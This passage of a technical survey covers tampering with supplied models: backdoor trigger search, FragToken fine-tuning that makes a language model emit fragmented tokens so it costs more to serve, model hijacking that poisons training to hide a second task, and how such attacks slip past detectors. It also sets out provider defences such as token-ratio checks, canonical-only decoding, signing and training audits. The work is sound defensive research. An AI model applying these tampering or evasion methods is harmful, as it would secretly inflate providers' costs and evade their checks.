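Other methods search for triggers without assuming a particular task. Microsoft's scanner extracts fragments of memorised training data from a model and tests them as possible triggers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it may be less suited to longer summaries, which differ for every document. The method in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) doesn't run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the base model and a few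 clean fine-tuned versions, then ranks tokens by how strongly the unusual changes act on them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

Those backdoors made models agree with users' mistakes, so it is unknown whether the method works on length backdoors. Khilar also shows that an attacker who controls the training objective can hide the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor. An attacker who only contributes examples, as in the summary experiments, lacks that control. If the method works on length backdoors, a provider could use it to find a first candidate trigger, then measure whether that word lengthens the answers. This would take far less time than scanning the vocabulary.

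None of these searches helps when the extra cost is always present, as with a model that uses more tokens for the same text. The cost appears whatever phrase the provider tries, so there is no trigger to find.

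## A model that uses more tokens for the same text

FragToken, an attack that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, makes a language model write ordinary words as more, smaller tokens. The text looks normal to the user, but the model has to run more times to produce it. The attack affects ordinary requests, so the model always costs more to run.

The attacker is an outside contractor hired to fine-tune the model. The contractor trains it to split words into more tokens and delivers it with the original tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens and back.

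### One text, many token sequences

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding. Its developers start with single bytes, which in English text are single characters. They find the most common pair of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of text, add it to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeat this many thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The developers also record the merges in the order they made them.

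To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order until none fits. The same text therefore always gives the same result, its canonical token sequence. Decoding only joins the characters of each token, so different token sequences can produce the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "cat" with a space before it, which can be one token, two tokens (the space and "cat") or three (the space, "c" and "at").

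The number of token sequences that can encode a text grows exponentially with the text's length. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports 52 sequences for the word "Tokens" with the Llama 2 tokenizer and more than 10²⁶⁷ for the paper's own abstract. The canonical sequence for "Tokens" had nearly all the probability, because developers encode the training text with the tokenizer and a model normally learns only from canonical sequences. But the model can output any token in its vocabulary at each step, and further training can make smaller tokens more likely.

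Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "She is as beautiful as a rainbow." It normally takes eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. Their tampered model used 19. It left the short words whole but split "beautiful" into "b", "e", "a", "ut", "if", "u" and "l", and also split "rainbow".

An outsider probably could not get the same effect by splitting prompts into unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues gave ordinary models prompts split this way, the models still answered in canonical tokens.

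### The token inflation ratio

Wang and colleagues measure the waste with the token inflation ratio. For one answer, it is the number of tokens generated divided by the number in the canonical sequence for the same text. The rainbow sentence has a ratio of 19 ÷ 8, or about 2.4. For a set of N answers, they take the average:

ratio = (1/N) × Σ |z| / |E(D(z))|

Here z is the token sequence the model generated, D decodes it to text, E encodes that text canonically, and the vertical bars count tokens. An ordinary model scores almost exactly 1.

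The average of the ratios for individual answers can differ from the increase in the bill, because it gives a one-line answer as much weight as a long one. Suppose a model writes a 10-token answer as 50 tokens and a 400-token answer as 800. The ratios are 5 and 2, which average 3.5, but total output rises only from 410 tokens to 850, or 2.1-fold. On 50 ordinary requests, Wang and colleagues measured an average ratio of 3.65, but the tampered model generated only 2.56 times as many tokens as the original. Part of this gap arose because the tampered model's answers contained less text. The rest suggests that it broke up short answers more than long ones. Dividing total tokens generated by total canonical tokens gives a better estimate of the cost.

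### Accuracy falls as the pieces get smaller

In Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3.1-8B, versions that split text more finely had higher ratios but lower accuracy. Splitting everything into the smallest possible pieces gave a ratio of 4.11, but average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 81.88% to 72.41%. Their main version, which splits words less finely, had a ratio of 2.46 and an accuracy of 80.40%. Two other settings of the main method had accuracies of 81.11% at a ratio of 1.85 and 76.29% at 3.17. The model with the smallest pieces had also learned from different answers, so finer splitting may not explain all of its loss of accuracy.

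Knowledge that a model has learned with canonical tokens does not seem to transfer easily to very small ones. The model also has to read its own output, since each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues tested how well models read fragmented text without training for it. They split the prompts of 20 benchmarks into random smaller tokens, then into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. Models can evidently read broken-up words, but less well as the pieces shrink.

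Almost all of the damage from the finest splitting was in mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, dropped from 84.5% to 58.0%, while accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, rose by about one point. One likely reason is that a word problem takes several written steps, so the model has to build on more of the fragments it has already written.

The main version was tested on four models and three benchmarks: GSM8K, OpenBookQA and PIQA, which contains questions about everyday physical situations. The table compares each tampered model with its original.

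| Model | Average ratio | Average accuracy, original → tampered | Ratio on GSM8K | Accuracy on GSM8K, original → tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.46 | 81.9% → 80.4% | 1.95 | 84.5% → 78.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.99 | 68.7% → 75.4% | 1.47 | 81.7% → 78.7% |
| Falcon3-7B | 2.09 | 83.6% → 82.1% | 1.60 | 88.7% → 83.9% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 2.23 | 82.3% → 81.6% | 1.80 | 79.9% → 74.7% |

Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor, which is true on average because accuracy on two of the three benchmarks mostly held steady or rose. On the third, mathematics, every model lost between three and six points. A provider that ran a mathematics test before and after the contractor's work could see the drop but might not suspect tampering, because legitimate fine-tuning for another purpose can also make a model worse at mathematics.

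OLMo-2's higher average comes mainly from OpenBookQA, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 71.2%. A control model fine-tuned on the same answers in canonical tokens scored 50.8%, so the extra training alone does not explain the increase, and neither does anything else in the results.

The benchmarks may understate the effect on a chat service. On requests similar to those used in training, the tampered Llama model had a ratio of 4.01, compared with 2.46 on the benchmarks. Wang and colleagues also tested changes to the provider's settings. The ratio stayed between 2.40 and 2.50 when they changed how randomly the model picked tokens or when they stored its weights at lower precision. A strong penalty on repeated tokens lowered the ratio to 1.55, but also cut even the original model's accuracy to about 55%.

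### What it costs to serve

Wang and colleagues served the original and tampered Llama models with vLLM and sent 50 ordinary requests to each, with output capped at 2,048 tokens. The tampered model generated 2.56 times as many tokens and took 2.44 times as long, but its answers were 10.3% shorter, averaging 1,347 characters instead of 1,501. Each character therefore took about 2.7 times as long to generate.

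The output cap may explain some of the missing text. The cap limits tokens, so a model that splits words into more tokens reaches it after fewer words. If the model uses 2.85 times as many tokens for the same text, a rough estimate from these figures, a cap of 2,048 tokens fits only the text that would normally take about 720.

The problem is clearer in another test, where each request also asked for a thorough answer. The original model wrote 887 tokens on average and the tampered one wrote 2,020, so nearly all the tampered model's answers must have reached the cap or come close. At the average ratio of 4.77, an answer of that length holds only as much text as about 430 normal tokens, roughly half of what the original wrote. Users would probably complain about cut-off answers, and a provider that raised the cap in response would pay still more.

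Wang and colleagues also ran FragToken on the same mixes of hostile and ordinary requests as in the earlier attacks. The table gives the time taken relative to the original model.

| Attack | All requests hostile | 20% hostile | 10% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FragToken, which needs no hostile requests | 2.44 | 2.76 | 2.56 |
| P-DoS, repetitive version, with its trigger | 9.51 | 2.95 | 1.88 |
| LoopLLM, prompts that cause repetition | 2.18 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
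| Asking for a long answer | 1.69 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

FragToken's multiple changes slightly from column to column only because the mixes contain different questions. The other attacks have less effect as ordinary traffic increases, but when attack traffic made up 20% of the mix, P-DoS still added slightly more time than FragToken. The two attacks add equal time at a share somewhere between 10% and 20%.

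That break-even point depends heavily on the output cap. At the 50-fold maximum that a 16,384-token cap allows, the triggered attack would add as many tokens as FragToken if about 3% of requests contained the trigger. Few services would see a share that high. For a busy service with a sensible cap, FragToken is more expensive because it is always on.

Wang and colleagues also combined FragToken with longer text by training a further version of the tampered Llama model to write more. On the benchmarks, the original model took 0.42 seconds per question, the FragToken model 0.86 and the combined version 2.63. The longer text lowered average accuracy by another 2.4 points, to 78.0%. The researchers did not test how easy the combined version would be to detect.

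Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, discuss a proposal to charge customers per character instead of per token. A customer would pay the same for the same text however the model split it into tokens, and the provider would have a stronger reason to look for the cause of its rising costs. Chatzi and colleagues warn that the provider's profit would vary from token to token, which may discourage companies from charging this way.

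### Five checks that missed the extra tokens

Wang and colleagues describe FragToken as covert because the five checks they also tried on P-DoS failed to distinguish the tampered model from the original. Together, the checks flagged 9 of 50 answers from the tampered model (18%) and 11 of 50 from the original (22%), so the flags on the tampered model were probably false alarms. The same checks flagged 84 to 100% of cases involving four kinds of optimised prompts.

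But none of the five checks tests for what FragToken changes. FragToken doesn't alter requests, so the two checks on requests gave the same result for both models, 4% each. It also doesn't make the model repeat itself, so there was no added repetition for the repetition check to detect.

The last two are the versions of Yu and colleagues' RecurrentDetector. Before running them, Wang and colleagues decoded each answer to text, re-encoded it canonically and kept the first eight tokens. Re-encoding removes the fragmentation, so the rainbow sentence would go from 19 tokens back to its usual eight before the detector examined it. The original RecurrentDetector works on tokens as the model generates them, so these results do not show how it would respond to fragmented output.

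The combined figures leave out a separate flag for answers longer than about 1,840 tokens. The experiment shows that FragToken avoids detectors built for odd prompts and endless loops, but a provider that compares the number of tokens with the text should find it easily.

### Comparing the tokens with the text

Such a provider needs to know which tokens the model actually generated. Many services keep only the text, and encoding saved text always gives the canonical sequence, so the ratio would come out as 1 for any model. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes an option that returns the exact token IDs, the numbers that identify each token, along with the text. The provider can then calculate the ratio in four steps:

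1. Save the IDs of the generated tokens, leaving out special ones such as the end-of-sequence token.
2. Decode them to text.
3. Encode that text with a copy of the tokenizer from the model's original publisher.
4. Divide the number of generated tokens by the number of canonical ones.

The third step uses the publisher's copy of the tokenizer because a dishonest supplier could alter the tokenizer too. For a rough check, the provider needs only the text and the number of tokens generated, which most serving software records. In the 50-request test, the original model produced about 4.6 characters per token and the tampered one about 1.6. The full list of token IDs also shows which words the model splits.

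This comparison doesn't require a reference model, unlike most in this field, because the canonical sequence provides the baseline for every answer. The provider can therefore run the check on live traffic, whatever the mix of easy and hard questions. It would also catch a version that split words only when a trigger appeared, if the logs included some triggered requests.

An attacker could try to stay below the alarm threshold by splitting fewer words, but that would also waste fewer tokens. If total output never exceeds 1.1 times the canonical count, splitting words can add at most 10% to the number of tokens. The ratio does not measure needless text, so a provider still has to monitor answer length separately.

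### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

Ordinary models also produce some noncanonical answers, so a single one is not evidence of tampering. Geh and colleagues found that the share of noncanonical outputs grows as models write more, mostly in code and in languages other than English. Sometimes the model is more likely to use a noncanonical split. Google's Gemma tokenizer divides "tongueless" into "tong", "uel" and "ess", but the model gave "tongue" and "less" a slightly higher probability, 52% against 47%. That split uses fewer tokens than the canonical one, so the ratio for a single word can be below 1.

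Chatzi and colleagues measured how often such differences occur and how large they are. They gave several models 100 short tasks of each kind, such as translating a sentence or correcting its spelling, and ran each task 100 times. Two open models produced German text with noncanonical tokenization in 5 to 29% of outputs, depending on the model and task. In one example, the same German sentence came out once as 26 tokens and once as 28. When the same German text came out with different token counts, the longest version had up to 15% more tokens than the shortest.

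The ratio for fragmented output should be far above that range. Even if 29% of answers were noncanonical and each of those was 15% longer than necessary, the average ratio would be only about 1.04. The lowest average Wang and colleagues report for a tampered model on any benchmark is 1.47. A provider can therefore measure the normal variation for its own languages and tasks and set an alarm well above it. The alarm should use an average over many answers, because Chatzi and colleagues found that a model that splits a word oddly once usually does so again later in the same answer.

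Software around the model can also cause a mismatch. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) lists two causes: a program may rewrite the model's tool calls, for instance with different spacing, or the markers that separate turns in a conversation may differ. In both cases, the saved text is no longer exactly what the model wrote. A provider can avoid this by decoding the token IDs directly instead of using text that another program has processed.

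*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that developers who train models by reinforcement learning need the exact tokens the model generated, and that encoding the text again may not recover them. Some training systems therefore already store the original token IDs. A provider can use the same records to look for fragmentation.

A character such as an emoji can take several bytes, so an output cap may cut it off partway. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* that common software packages silently ignore the resulting decoding errors, so the decoded text may not match the tokens. They recommend working with bytes instead. The mismatch should hardly affect an average over thousands of answers, but it can cause puzzling results for a single answer.

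### Allowing only canonical tokens

A provider could also prevent the model from using noncanonical tokens. Vieira and colleagues propose two ways to do this. "Canonicality by conditioning" restricts the model's choices as it generates text and needs no training. "Canonicality by construction" builds the restriction into the model and then fine-tunes the model.

The simplest form of the first version works one token at a time. Before the serving program picks a token, it removes every candidate that would make the sequence noncanonical and scales up the probabilities of the rest. This is quick because the program only has to compare each candidate with the token before it. Vieira and colleagues prove that, with byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical.

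Chatzi and colleagues developed the same idea independently and measured its effect on the speed and task scores of ordinary models. They put the tokens in a random order weighted by probability and take the first one that passes. Time per token in German rose by 0% to 15%. Scores on most tasks fell by 0.01 or 0.02, for example from 0.72 to 0.70 in translation, which is within the margin of error.

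If the canonical candidates together have probability p, the method needs fewer than 1/p checks per token on average. For an ordinary model, p is usually close to 1. If p were only 5% for a tampered model, each token could take up to 20 checks on average. Each check takes little compute compared with running the model, so speed is probably not the main obstacle.

The quality of the text could suffer much more. Suppose a tampered model starts the word "beautiful" with the token "b", including the space before it. The program has to allow this token because it appears in some canonical sequences. But "beautiful" is a single token in canonical form, so no canonical sequence can now complete the word. The program blocks the next token, and the model has to write something else. This seldom happens with an ordinary model, but it might happen in every sentence with a model trained to split words.

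Vieira and colleagues recognise that choosing one token at a time can lead to such dead ends. Their exact alternative lets the model write a whole answer, discards it if any part is noncanonical, and starts again. This preserves the relative probabilities of the canonical answers, but it is impractical for a model that often splits words. If each of 100 tokens had a 90% chance of being canonical, only about one answer in 38,000 would pass. As a compromise, the model can write several restricted answers and choose among them by weight, but writing three answers would cost more than the fragmentation did.

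The fast check on neighbouring tokens is also occasionally wrong. Many tokenizers first cut text at spaces and punctuation, so whether a pair is canonical can depend on the text around it. This happens with two line breaks in a row in GPT-2's tokenizer. Vieira and colleagues had to add a list of exceptions to keep the program from blocking valid text. They also warn that the restriction could make models less reliable with rare or unconventional spellings.

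Canonicality by construction might suit a tampered model better, because training could teach it to choose the whole word from the start. But it requires a training run, and the evidence so far comes from two small GPT-2 models. Models fine-tuned with the restriction predicted new text only slightly better than those fine-tuned normally. Vieira and colleagues did not measure how well the models answered questions.

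There seems to be no published test of either version on a model trained to split words. Vieira and colleagues and Chatzi and colleagues used ordinary models. Wang and colleagues did not include canonical-only decoding among their defences or test whether further training on canonical text would undo the attack.

Providers that already restrict the form of a model's output do not get this protection automatically. Many services force a model to choose from a fixed list, such as the names of available tools. Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, explain that common programs for enforcing such lists, including Outlines and XGrammar, check only the characters, so they would accept "medical_billing" in any combination of tokens that spells it. This made no difference in tests with an ordinary Qwen model, which always used the canonical tokens,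 but a model trained to split words could take advantage of it at every step. Xu and Bouyarmane note that providers can add a canonical-only rule.

A provider can test canonical-only decoding on its own model fairly cheaply by running the same questions with and without the restriction. It should compare accuracy as well as token counts, because the restriction may bring token counts back to normal but make the answers less accurate.

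## Models that secretly perform a second task for an outsider

FragToken and the attacks before it make individual requests more expensive. In model hijacking, each request costs about as much as usual, but some requests come from an outsider who uses the model for a task its owner never offered. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced the attack. The attacker poisons the training data so that a classifier learns a hidden task as well as its advertised one. Once the model is online, the attacker sends it work through the public interface, and the owner pays for the computation. Salem and colleagues call this parasitic computing.

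### One set of labels for two tasks

A CIFAR-10 classifier has ten labels. An attacker who wants it to read handwritten digits makes a private list that pairs each label with a digit, from "airplane" for 0 and "automobile" for 1 up to "ship" for 8 and "truck" for 9. To read an 8, the attacker blends the image of the digit into a photograph of a frog, for example, and sends the result to the model. The model returns "ship", which looks to the owner like an ordinary mistake but which the attacker reads as 8.

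A separate neural network does the blending, producing an image that looks roughly like an ordinary photograph but keeps the features of the digit. The attacker uses this network first to make the poisoned training examples and later to disguise every request. When Salem and colleagues sent undisguised digits to the hijacked models, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing, so an owner who tested the model with plain digits would find no sign of the second task.

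The hijacked CIFAR-10 classifier classified 99% of disguised digits correctly, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 89.2%, half a percentage point below a clean model's. When the hidden task was to sort CelebA portraits into eight classes, the success rate was only 73.7%, and accuracy on the main task fell by 3.8 points. Salem and colleagues attribute the gap to faces being more complex than digits and more similar to CIFAR-10 photographs. The result for digits is therefore close to a best case for an attacker.

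The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. For digits, 10,000 disguised images were enough, or 17% of the training set. Faces took 40,000, or 44%. The labels follow the attacker's list and not the visible photograph, so about nine in ten disguised images would look mislabelled if the pairing is random. Even in the digit experiment, that is 15% of the whole training set, and anyone who has the data should be able to detect the mislabelling with a trusted classifier.

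Later attackers may need fewer examples. *Osmosis Distillation* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hides the second task in a small synthetic dataset of the kind developers download to fine-tune a model quickly, and reports that 50 images per class are enough. *Enjoy Without Payment* (Zhao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also poisons fine-tuning data, and describes the attacker as free-riding on the victim's service.

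### Text, extra classes and untouched models

Image classifiers can also be hijacked to sort text, as Zhang, Salem and colleagues (2024) showed in *Vera Verto*. They converted each piece of text into numbers with BERT, an older language model, and blended those numbers into a photograph. The hijacked classifiers identified the topic of news articles with 94 to 95% accuracy and the star rating of Yelp reviews with 65 to 68%. Star ratings are hard to predict, and even a dedicated text model was only one to four percentage points more accurate. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) had already extended hijacking to models that generate text.

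In these image attacks, the hidden task cannot have more classes than the main one. *CAMH* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes that limit by using the classifier's scores. A classifier gives every label a score and normally reports the label with the highest one. Two images may both be labelled "ship", but the second-highest score may be for "truck" in one and "bird" in the other. An outsider who sees all the scores can use such differences to tell more than ten classes apart.

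In CAMH, the attacker controls the training, as a contractor or as a publisher on a model hub, and trains a small extra layer that converts the model's scores into answers to the hidden task. The attacker keeps this layer and delivers the rest of the model. For most pairs of tasks, the hijacked model reached more than 85% of the accuracy of a model trained only for the hidden task, and kept about 98% of its accuracy on the main one. When a ten-class digit reader had to recognise 43 types of traffic sign, the hidden-task figure fell to just over 60%.

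*SnatchML* (Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) showed that an outsider may not need to tamper with training. The outsider collects at least one labelled example of each hidden class, sends the examples to an untampered model and saves the scores. A new input then gets the label of the example whose scores are most similar. With one network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, this method distinguished viral from bacterial infections 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It worked less well on other tasks, and scores from age classifiers revealed a person's gender only 55 to 61% of the time.

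A model repurposed in this way has not been tampered with, so vetting its supplier would not help. The method even worked on networks with random, untrained weights. This suggests that the model sometimes does little more than turn inputs into comparable numbers, which an outsider could do with a free network.

### What the provider pays

In a hypothetical case, a provider rents an accelerator for $2 an hour that can classify 100 images a second. Customers send 50 images a second and a hijacker sends 10 more, which raises the workload by 20%. The hijacker uses 10% of the machine's capacity, worth $0.20 an hour, or $146 in a 730-hour month. The cost multiplier stays at 1, so comparing the model's cost per image with a reference model's doesn't reveal the hijacking.

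The provider's actual loss depends on how busy the accelerator is. In this case it would otherwise be half idle, so the hidden requests add little cost beyond electricity. If customers were already using all of its capacity, the provider would have to rent a second one for $1,460 a month or let requests queue.

Some versions of the attack use several requests for each answer. *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents HijackFL, in which the attacker helps train a shared model but submits only honest updates. The attacker then studies the model and designs one disguise pattern for each hidden class. To classify an image, they submit a copy with each pattern and see which copy gets the strongest response. With nine hidden classes, ten answers a second require 90 requests a second. In the example above, that load would use $1.80 of capacity an hour,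 or about $1,300 a month, and the provider would need a second accelerator.

The provider loses money only if access is free or costs a flat fee. If it charges more per request than the request costs to serve, it profits from the hijacker's requests. Salem and colleagues therefore describe parasitic computing as a risk for models with free public access.

### When hijacking would save the outsider money

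Salem and colleagues argue that the attacker saves the cost of hosting a model, which they put at $0.11 to $2.44 an hour on Google's European service in 2021. Over a month of continuous use, that is $80 to $1,781. But the attacker saves the full amount only if everything else is free:

saving = cost of running one's own model − cost of disguising requests − access fees − preparation

Disguising the inputs can take as much computation as the outsider saves by using the victim's model. The layer sizes that Salem and colleagues list for their blending network come to about 0.6 million weights, and a network no larger than that can read handwritten digits almost perfectly by itself. An outsider who has to run the blending network for every request could run a digit reader on the same machine instead. Reusing the blending network against other victims spreads out the work of training it, but the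 outsider still has to run it for each request.

Vera Verto makes even less economic sense. The attacker fine-tunes BERT on the hidden task, runs it on every piece of text, and passes the result to somebody else's image classifier. The fine-tuned BERT could classify the text directly with one small output layer. The standard version of BERT also has about 110 million weights, ten times as many as the ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues hijacked.

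CAMH spares the attacker more work. For each request, the attacker only adds a fixed pattern to the image and applies the extra layer, which needs about 430 weights to turn 10 scores into 43 answers. This avoids nearly all the work of running a classifier, but the savings are small. At the illustrative rate above, a million classifications cost $5.56, so someone who needed a million a day would save about $170 a month. To get those savings, the attacker would have to train a model good enough for a company to adopt, and would lose them whenever the company replaced it. Small classifiers such as MobileNetV2, one of HijackFL's targets, can also run on phones people already own.

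The 2021 prices are a poor guide to today's saving, which depends on the current cost of a classification. An hourly rate doesn't show how much a newer chip gets done in that hour, and the $0.99 to $2.48 that Zhang and colleagues quote in 2024 is for a different service, renting one older accelerator. If the cost of a classification has halved since 2021, the CAMH attacker's $170 becomes $85, while the labour of getting the model adopted and the risk of being caught stay the same. If a shortage of accelerators pushes the cost up, hijacking becomes more attractive.

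Hijacking could save more if the hidden task needed a much larger model. But a general chatbot will sort reviews or news articles for anyone who asks, so an outsider with free access to one rarely needs to hide the task in its weights. Hijacking is cheaper than running a small model only when access is free, the volume is high, the disguise takes almost no work, and the victim keeps the model for a long time. Concealing who is performing a task is a stronger motive for hijacking than saving on hosting.

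### Defences against hijacking

Removing the disguise from incoming images usually makes the model worse at its main task too. Salem and colleagues passed every image through a network trained to clean up ordinary photographs. The hidden tasks' success rates fell to 11% and 18%, but accuracy on the main task dropped by 37 to 42 points. In tests by He and colleagues, four filters were applied to a traffic-sign model that secretly read house numbers. Two barely affected the hidden task, and the other two weakened it but cut traffic-sign accuracy from 91% to 31% and 36%. Salem and colleagues also looked for answers with unusual confidence, but confidence levels for disguised and ordinary images overlapped too much to tell them apart.

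Checking the training data was more effective against Vera Verto. Zhang and colleagues discarded examples that lay too far from the average for their label. This reduced accuracy on the hidden task almost to the level of guessing, but it also lowered accuracy on the main task by about 15 points on average. The defender also needs some data known to be clean.

Other defences use a particular attack's requirements:

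- **Returning only the label** would deprive CAMH of the scores it needs, and SnatchML too unless the outsider can see inside the model. It would not stop the original attack or Vera Verto, which use only the label.
- **Comparing requests with one another** can expose HijackFL, because one copy in each set gets a different response from the rest. A detector based on this cut success from 92.75% to about 12%. The attacker can evade it by sending the copies at different times among ordinary requests.
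- **Searching for repeated backgrounds** might expose Vera Verto. Zhang and colleagues blended all their text into only 100 photographs, so heavy use would produce many near-copies. An attacker could use more photographs, and this check seems to be untested.
- **Using a smaller model** can weaken SnatchML. When Ghorbel and colleagues made the layers of the pneumonia network a tenth as wide, success at telling infections apart from the scores fell from 76% to 54%, while pneumonia detection stayed at 85%. With access to the network's internal values, the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. The smaller model should also cost less to run.

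Ghorbel and colleagues also trained models to unlearn a specific hidden task. In one test, this lowered an emotion classifier's accuracy from 94% to 67% without making SnatchML less successful at identifying people. The developer also has to guess the hidden task in advance.

Rate limits reduce the cost without requiring the provider to detect anything. If each free account can send 1,000 images a day, one account in the example above could use at most about half a cent of capacity a day. A hijacker who wanted ten answers a second would need 864 accounts, or 7,776 if each answer took nine requests, as in HijackFL. The provider still has to prevent people from opening accounts in bulk, and an attacker who has hijacked several companies' models can spread the requests across those models.

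### Legal exposure

A rate limit does less to address the other risk Salem and colleagues raise, that an owner could be blamed for a service they did not know they were offering. Their examples include a seemingly harmless image classifier that secretly identifies people in pornography or guesses people's sexuality from their faces. Zhang and colleagues call this risk the main threat from hijacking. They argue that the hidden task need not be accurate or heavily used, because one successful case might be enough to hold the owner accountable.

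Salem and colleagues cite no statute or court case, so their paper does not establish that an unwitting owner would be liable. Liability would presumably depend on the country, the task and what the owner knew or should have checked. The owner's records might not settle the question, since they would contain only odd-looking photographs and ordinary labels. An investigator would need the attacker's list or, for CAMH, the extra layer to show what the labels meant.

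Ghorbel and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that the owner misuses the model. A company could buy an emotion classifier from a reputable vendor, show regulators that nobody had altered it, and still use its outputs to identify people. In their tests with 85 people, one such classifier picked the right person roughly 30 to 40% of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing. They argue that the European Union's AI Act, which classifies systems largely by their intended use, could miss such misuse.

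## What a deploying provider can check, limit and repair

Each defence described so far suits one kind of tampering, but a provider that receives a model does not know which kind it contains, if any. The provider therefore has to start with checks that do not assume a particular attack.

### Establishing which files arrived

The easiest check is to find out who supplied the files and whether they have changed since. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing any part of the file changes the digest. The supplier signs the model's digest with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how Sigstore, a common signing system, lets publishers sign files without having to protect a long-lived key. The publisher logs in through an identity service, receives a short-lived certificate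 and signs the file, and Sigstore adds the signature to a public log.

Provenance records in the SLSA format give a file's source and the environment in which the supplier built it, while a bill of materials lists its components. For hidden running costs, these records are useful mainly because the provider can use them to identify which reference model to fetch. If the supplier cannot name the exact base model, the provider has nothing to compare the file with.

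The provider should also pin the version, which means writing the approved digest into its own configuration so that the serving system refuses any other file. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026), pinning protects against corrupted files, compromised storage and redirected links. A signature protects against replacement by anyone who lacks the supplier's key, even if they control the storage. But a supplier can sign many files, so a provider that checks only the signature might load a newer version it never tested.

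Operators still have to set up these checks by hand. Kliukovkin has proposed building them into KServe, a widely used platform for serving models. The checks can delay delivery, since the weights of a large model can exceed 100 gigabytes. In Kliukovkin's benchmark, computing the digest during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while rereading the files afterwards added up to 53%.

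The pin has to cover templates and configuration files as well as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers often sign only some of the files and leave templates and configuration files open to change. A changed template can raise running costs by adding an instruction to answer at length, and a changed configuration file can do so by naming the wrong end-of-sequence token. If the supplier delivers an adapter, the check should cover the base model and the adapter together, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) recommends.

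Model hubs scan the models they host for other dangers. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hugging Face checks uploads for malware, suspicious code and leaked credentials. A model that wastes computation would pass all of these checks.

### Why a signed file can still be dishonest

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the supplier could have tampered with the model before signing it.

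The gap is widest for converted models. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a developer typically signs the full-precision weights, while users run a quantised copy made by someone else. The converter can sign that copy, but the signature does not link it to the developer's original. To establish the link, an outsider has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

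The published information is rarely enough for a provider to reproduce a quantised model file. Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, and none recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. They tried to reproduce the main 4-bit files from four repositories that disclosed more than most, and failed with all of them. They then worked out two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the network. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. A provider can avoid the problem by downloading the developer's signed weights and converting them itself.

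If a model file does not exactly match the reference copy, it is hard to tell tampering from harmless rounding differences. Liu and Tsai's statistical tests could detect changes scattered evenly through a file when these affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but the tests missed a targeted edit to the model's token representations. The deadlock attack on reasoning models makes a similar edit, so an approximate comparison might miss it.

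Even an exact match proves only that the conversion was faithful. If the full-precision weights already contain a backdoor, a faithful conversion will copy it.

### Auditing an outsourced fine-tuning job

A provider that hires a contractor to fine-tune a model expects the weights to change, so it needs evidence about the training. A supplier can sign datasets as well as models, and *Sentry* (2025) presents a system for authenticating both. But *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that there is still no efficient way to tie a signed dataset to the model trained on it.

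*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a system called AFTUNE. The client supplies the training data and settings, and the contractor runs the job on ordinary accelerators. AFTUNE divides the job into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. At the edges of each block, the contractor saves the values passing through the network and sends their digests to the client. After training, the client picks some blocks to check. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that the contractor cannot interfere with, repeats those blocks and compares the results with the saved values, allowing for rounding.

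The contractor computes the digests but cannot choose them freely. Each block must start from the values its neighbours ended with, and the chain leads back to the original base model and the client's data. The contractor must also commit to every digest before learning which blocks the client will check.

If the contractor has altered k blocks and the client checks a random share r of them all, the chance of catching at least one altered block is about

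1 − (1 − r)^k

Cheating that affects much of the job is therefore easy to catch. For Llama-3.1-8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would have an 87% chance of exposing a contractor who skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the contractor had replaced 10% of the training examples, checking 10% of the blocks that read in the data would have a 98% chance of revealing it. An edit confined to one block is much harder to find, because the chance of detecting it equals the fraction of blocks checked, so the client would have to check half the blocks for an even chance.

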